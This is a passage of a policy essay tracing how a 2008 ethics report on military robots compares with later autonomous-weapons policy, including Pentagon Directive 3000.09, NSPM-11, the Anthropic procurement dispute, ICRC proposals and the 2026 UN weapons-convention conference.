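Hardly any documentary evidence connects these actions to the report. Neither version of Directive 3000.09 cites it, nor do the UN principles. But Pentagon directives cite laws and other official documents, and the UN principles cite no literature, so neither would have cited the report even if the drafters had read it. The National Research Council and Christof Heyns did cite it, but they were advisers with no power to make policy.

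Two of the conclusions contain an example specific enough to follow up. One called for a study of how the Federal Aviation Administration handled drones in American airspace, which Lin and colleagues had not examined themselves. Congress ordered the agency in 2012 to integrate civilian drones into that airspace, and its rules for small commercial drones took effect in 2016. Companies that wanted to fly drones did much of the lobbying for these changes, so military ethics had little influence on them.

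In the other example, Lin and colleagues complained that there was little information on American plans for military robots in space. Sixteen months later the Air Force launched the X-37B, a small uncrewed spaceplane that can stay in orbit for more than two years and land by itself. The government has described some of the spaceplane's experiments but has said little about its overall purpose.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

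According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the main American policy on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued in November 2012. The directive uses the now usual definition, that such weapons act "without further intervention by a human operator" (quoted by the Federation of American Scientists when the directive appeared). It does not ban them, but it requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

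The directive requires an "appropriate" level of human judgement. In 2018 the United States told other governments that this level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that human judgement does not require manual control. A ship's captain who decides when to switch on a defensive gun can therefore satisfy the directive even if nobody approves each shot. This standard is much looser than "eyes on target", which the 2008 report treated as a general legal requirement.

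Before the military can start formal development of a new autonomous weapon, senior officials have to approve it, and they have to approve it again before it enters service. Several kinds of weapon are exempt. Applied to machines like those in the report, the rules work roughly as follows:

| Weapon | Special review? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Predator whose operator chooses the target | No | It is only semi-autonomous |
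| A Phalanx gun shooting at missiles | No | Sailors supervise it, and it defends a crewed ship against objects |
| A jammer that finds enemy radars by itself | No | It uses non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment |
| A sentry gun that can fire at people by itself | Yes | The exemption for defending a base does not cover human targets |
| A robot that searches a town for fighters | Yes | It chooses which people to attack |

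The rules for the Phalanx and the sentry gun differ because the Phalanx shoots at objects and the sentry gun shoots at people. John Canning's proposal that robots should target weapons, which Lin and colleagues thought worth exploring, depends on the same distinction. But Canning was a Navy engineer, and the report's bibliography lists a paper on armed autonomous systems that he and others presented in 2004, so his idea could have reached the Pentagon much more directly than through a philosophy report. The directive is also weaker than his proposal, because officials may still approve a weapon that targets people.

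The directive is closest to the report on loss of control. Like the report's entry on robots running amok, it lists malfunctions, programming errors and hacking among the causes of failure. It also requires designers to keep unauthorised people from taking control of a weapon. If an armed drone that relies on a human to choose its targets loses contact with its operator, it must not start choosing new ones by itself. This partly addresses the risk the report raises of a robot that nobody can switch off, since an enemy who jams the link can't turn a remotely operated weapon into an autonomous one.

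### Realistic tests without a passing mark

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon has to work in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries", and engineers must test it again after changing its software. The four stages of testing in the 2008 report do not include an enemy looking for a weakness, so the directive is better in that respect. Testing against such an enemy properly would include having some testers dress as civilians or wave white flags to see how the robot responds.

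The directive is the policy that most resembles the report's advice, but it leaves out the report's best-known idea, that a robot should do as well as a soldier. It sets no error rate, so officials could approve a weapon that makes more mistakes than soldiers do, or reject one that makes fewer. The omission may be sensible, since nobody has measured how often soldiers shoot the wrong person.

The Pentagon also rejected part of the reasoning behind the fifth conclusion. Lin and colleagues wanted engineers to program robots to obey the laws of war. The 2023 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, instead requires the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to use appropriate care and follow those laws. The department's *Law of War Manual* (2015) explains that distinction and proportionality are duties of persons, and that an object can't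 have duties.

This has a commander, rather than the software, weigh the harm, so nobody has to find a number for how many civilian deaths are acceptable. It works well when an officer sends a missile against a particular radar, but badly for a robot on a week-long patrol, because the officer would have to judge on Monday whether an attack on Friday will be proportionate, without knowing who will be in the street.

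The directive doesn't settle the sixth conclusion either. It does not identify who should be held responsible if an officer takes appropriate care and the robot still kills civilians.

### The 2023 revision

The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023. Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the original, called this the first major update to the policy. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the text grew from 15 pages to 24 but set no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The new version added a flowchart showing officials when a weapon needs review, a working group to help them, and the AI ethical principles the department had adopted in 2020.

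The 2023 directive changed "human operator" to "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon. This makes little difference, since the directive defines an operator as a person. A more useful change was a limit on the area in which a weapon may attack. The 2012 text already required a weapon to finish its attack within the time its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions.

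The directive still does not cover cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, said other rules governed them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Lin and colleagues had written that their discussion might apply equally to military computer networks. The directive therefore leaves out attacking software, which Dubber and Lazar consider more dangerous than a runaway robot.

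It is hard to find out how the reviews have worked. Human Rights Watch (2023) quoted a congressional finding from 2019 that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review. When the group asked again in 2023, a Pentagon official would not discuss individual weapons. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed review, or the department had reviewed some in secret.

A law passed in December 2024 requires the Pentagon to report to Congress each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. This is the closest measure to the disclosure that Lin and colleagues asked for, although the public may learn very little from these reports.

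### Roadmaps, principles and a table of risks

The report objected that the Pentagon's 2007 roadmap for uncrewed vehicles never used the word "ethics." Later planners took up the subject. The 2009 roadmap said a human would control the decision to fire for a significant time to come, until concerns about law, safety and the rules of engagement were resolved. The Air Force went further in its May 2009 *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009–2047*. It wanted leaders to resolve ethical questions, including who is responsible for mistakes, before machines could make lethal decisions and early enough to guide the technology.

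That is almost exactly what Lin and colleagues had asked for in their report, released less than four months earlier. But the Air Force probably didn't get the idea from them. A plan covering nearly 40 years takes a long time to write and approve, and Sharkey, Sparrow and Arkin had been raising the same questions in public since at least 2007.

The "warrior code of ethics" for robots has no counterpart in these policies. The Pentagon's five AI principles from 2020 are standards for an institution and its equipment, and none requires a robot to have a soldier's virtues. "Governable", for example, means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

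In their seventh conclusion, on assessing risk, Lin and colleagues overlooked a safety standard the Pentagon already had for military equipment. MIL-STD-882 combines the severity of an accident with its probability, two of the report's five factors. In the 2012 edition, an accident that could kill someone is "catastrophic". If it is also "remote", meaning unlikely but possible during the life of the equipment, the risk is "serious" and a fairly senior official must decide whether to accept it. The standard therefore addresses who decides whether a risk is acceptable, a question Lin and colleagues found difficult.

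The standard's severity table omits the report's other three factors, which concern consent and who bears the risk. A fault that could kill a trained gunner gets the same severity as one that could kill a child walking past. A loss of $10 million also counts as catastrophic, so the table gives the destruction of an expensive robot the same severity as a death. The report's list was better on this point and would have been worth adding to the standard.

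### Fewer testers and a new deadline

Since 2025 American policy has moved away from the report's advice not to rush. In May of that year the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 people to 46. Congress had created the office in 1983 to check independently whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Hegseth expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year and to help weapons reach the troops faster.

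The cut halved the staff of the office that can tell Congress when one of the armed services has tested its own weapon badly. The services still run their own tests, and a robot still needs as many trials as before to demonstrate a low error rate, but fewer people now check whether it has had them.

The Pentagon made the change in priorities explicit in its AI strategy of January 2026, telling officials that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its makers intend. Lin and colleagues had recognised that delay has drawbacks, but concluded that the danger of fatal faults made lengthy testing necessary.

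On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires it to review the directive every year after that. According to Small Wars Journal, the aim is to keep the use of autonomous weapons within the chain of command. The journal also reports that the memorandum makes commanders at every level personally accountable for preventing AI from censoring speech, spreading ideological bias or enabling unauthorised surveillance, which would not settle who is legally responsible for a wrongful killing.

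Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the pace in a letter to Hegseth. He wrote that the existing directive kept weapons within a geographical area and allowed people to stop them, and asked what would protect troops if a new version shortened testing (Gallego, 2026). One of his six questions was about friendly fire from autonomous systems (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). Another was whether enemies might deliberately cause an accident so that allies would stop hosting American forces.

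That second question improves on the 2008 report, which raised the concern that enemies would capture or reprogram a robot. An enemy may be able to exploit a robot without doing either. For example, if a robot fires at anyone carrying a long metal object, an enemy can pay a farmer to carry a pipe past it and film the shooting.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's autonomous weapons definitions don't need an overhaul*, and it isn't clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The article also notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous in service only because of doctrine and policy. An army could therefore change what such a weapon does without modifying it, so the wording of the directive matters more than it did in 2012.

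The military is reorganising around these weapons. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Hegseth announced the command on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described a memo issued two months later that set deadlines for establishing it. The report's warning that deadlines would cause a rush was premature in 2008, when Congress had set targets that the military missed. It is more plausible now, because the Pentagon is setting the deadlines itself and has fewer people to check the results.

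### The dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Hegseth also told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a category meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes this as unprecedented coercive action.

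Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The report's second conclusion was similar. But Lin and colleagues expected the armed forces to decide when a robot was ready, and did not consider what should happen if a supplier disagreed with the military.

The Pentagon also has a reasonable argument that an army can't rely on a weapon if the manufacturer might change or disable its software during a battle. The report's entry on unauthorised overrides describes a rogue officer, but a company with access to the software could cause the same problem. To prevent this, NSPM-11 requires contracts that stop suppliers from disabling critical systems without the government's approval. This doesn't settle the disagreement about reliability, because a supplier that can't switch a model off could still be right that the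 model makes too many mistakes.

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the courts have disagreed about the designations. In August a federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, with the majority accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

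A supplier's contract is a poor way to decide whether a weapon is safe enough. The company knows its model's weaknesses but not the military's plans, and it answers to shareholders. A strong independent testing office could judge this much better, which makes the 2025 cuts look worse.

### What allies wrote

Britain's Ministry of Defence dealt with many of the report's questions in *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a doctrine note of March 2011. The note discusses whether removing the risk to one's own side makes force more attractive. It also says that an aircraft could lawfully fire on the basis of its own sensors if someone could show that its control system properly assessed the principles of the laws of war and followed the rules of engagement. This condition is very close to the report's interim standard. But these ideas were common by 2011, so the resemblance alone does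 not show that the ministry took them from Lin and colleagues.

Britain defined autonomy more narrowly, counting a system as autonomous only if it could understand higher-level intent, as a junior officer does. No existing machine came close to this, so Britain could truthfully say it had no autonomous weapons while using machines that were autonomous under the report's definition. In 2018, a House of Lords committee complained that the British definition differed from those of other countries.

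In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee rejected lethal weapons that could change their own rules for attacking targets, but accepted more limited autonomy under human command. The 2008 report had called for preventing this kind of rewriting "at all costs". Engineers and philosophers had many other reasons to fear it, so this is probably another case of policy developing independently of the report.

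In 2023 the United States also launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 countries have endorsed. The declaration, which is not legally binding, calls for rigorous testing and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly.

### The UN's guiding principles

Lin and colleagues thought the spread of military robots would probably require new treaties and amendments to the laws of war, but they left this out of their eight conclusions. Governments have discussed the idea since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or can't be aimed at soldiers alone, and each type of weapon has its own protocol. The treaty's best precedent for rules on military robots is a 1995 protocol that banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely.

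In 2019 the members endorsed 11 guiding principles for autonomous weapons. Several match entries among the report's 24 issues:

| Guiding principle | Issue in the report | How they differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans remain responsible, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine | Unclear responsibility | The principle does not settle which human |
| Weapons operate within a responsible chain of human command | Attack decisions | The principle does not require anyone to see the target |
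| Developers consider hacking and false data | Robots running amok | The report also covers malfunctions and learning |
| Developers consider the spread of weapons, including to terrorists | Proliferation | The report mentions only nations |
| Risk assessment is part of design, testing and deployment | The first-generation problem | The report wants a gradual rollout |

Under another principle, governments should consider whether the technology could help armies obey the law. This is a much weaker form of the report's main argument for armed robots. A further principle is that machines should not be treated as if they were human. That principle would be hard to reconcile with a robot that has a soldier's virtues.

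The only personal connection is Lin's 2015 talk in Geneva. The principles that most resemble the report concern responsibility, hacking and proliferation, and his talk was not about any of these. Delegates had also heard from Arkin and Sharkey in 2014. The overlap shows that Lin and colleagues foresaw governments' concerns, but it does not show that governments learned of these issues from them.

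The principles omit much of the report's list, including whether robots make war easier to start, whether robots may refuse orders, and how they affect relations with an occupied population. The principles also don't forbid anything that was legal before.

### The Red Cross's limits and the report's workarounds

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed much firmer rules. It called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It proposed restricting the targets of other autonomous weapons, for example to objects that are military by nature, and limiting the area, duration and scale of their attacks. These weapons would also operate only where there are no civilians, and under effective human supervision.

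The report's workarounds use some of the same limits as the ICRC's recommendations. Canning's proposal restricts what the robot may shoot at, and the kill box restricts where. But Lin and colleagues offer these as alternatives that would let an army deploy a robot that can't reliably recognise civilians. A civilian who strayed into a kill box would have no safeguard, because the robot would treat him as an enemy. The ICRC combines the two limits and adds a ban on attacking people, which would give that civilian two safeguards.

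The report's kill box also has no time limit, although the risk to civilians grows the longer the robot is active. Suppose that civilians stray into an empty zone at random, about once every ten days on average. If the army switches the robot on for six hours, the chance that at least one civilian enters during that time is 1 − e^(−0.025), or about 2.5%. If the same robot stays on in the same zone for 30 days, the chance is 1 − e^(−3), or about 95%.

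Supporters of the ICRC's rules should admit that if a robot ever became better than soldiers at telling fighters from civilians, the ban on targeting people would keep it out of the situations where it could save the most lives. The ICRC's position therefore conflicts directly with the report's first conclusion. The drawback is small for now, because nobody has shown that such a robot exists.

In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (June 2026), the ICRC urged governments to start negotiating a new protocol that November, when the convention's members would hold their review conference. It followed this in August with a working paper on what a binding treaty should contain.

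### The conference of November 2026

Delegates already had a draft, which they called the rolling text. The 2025 versions describe an autonomous weapon much as the Pentagon does, and call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, they list limits on targets, duration, area and scale that closely resemble the ICRC's, but they leave out the ICRC's general ban on targeting people. Delegates had not agreed whether the final document would be binding.

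Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, asked the conference to open negotiations on rules. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 governments in favour of a binding agreement, about three quarters of the convention's 128 members if all 98 belong to it. But the convention works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

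The conference ended on 21 November without opening negotiations on a treaty. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin in 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement, while campaigners described it as a two-year delay.

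Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, blames Russia for blocking formal negotiations, whereas CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker agreement to opposition from both Russia and the United States. Both accounts can be right, since one country may have refused to negotiate while the other helped soften the wording.

Lin and colleagues called the rush to develop these weapons "understandable and irresistible", because no country wants to give up a weapon that its rivals may keep. The conference somewhat supports that prediction. Willing governments could still negotiate a treaty outside the convention. Governments tired of consensus negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines that way, without the United States, Russia or China. Such a treaty would not bind the largest makers of autonomous weapons, but it could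 stop its members from buying them.
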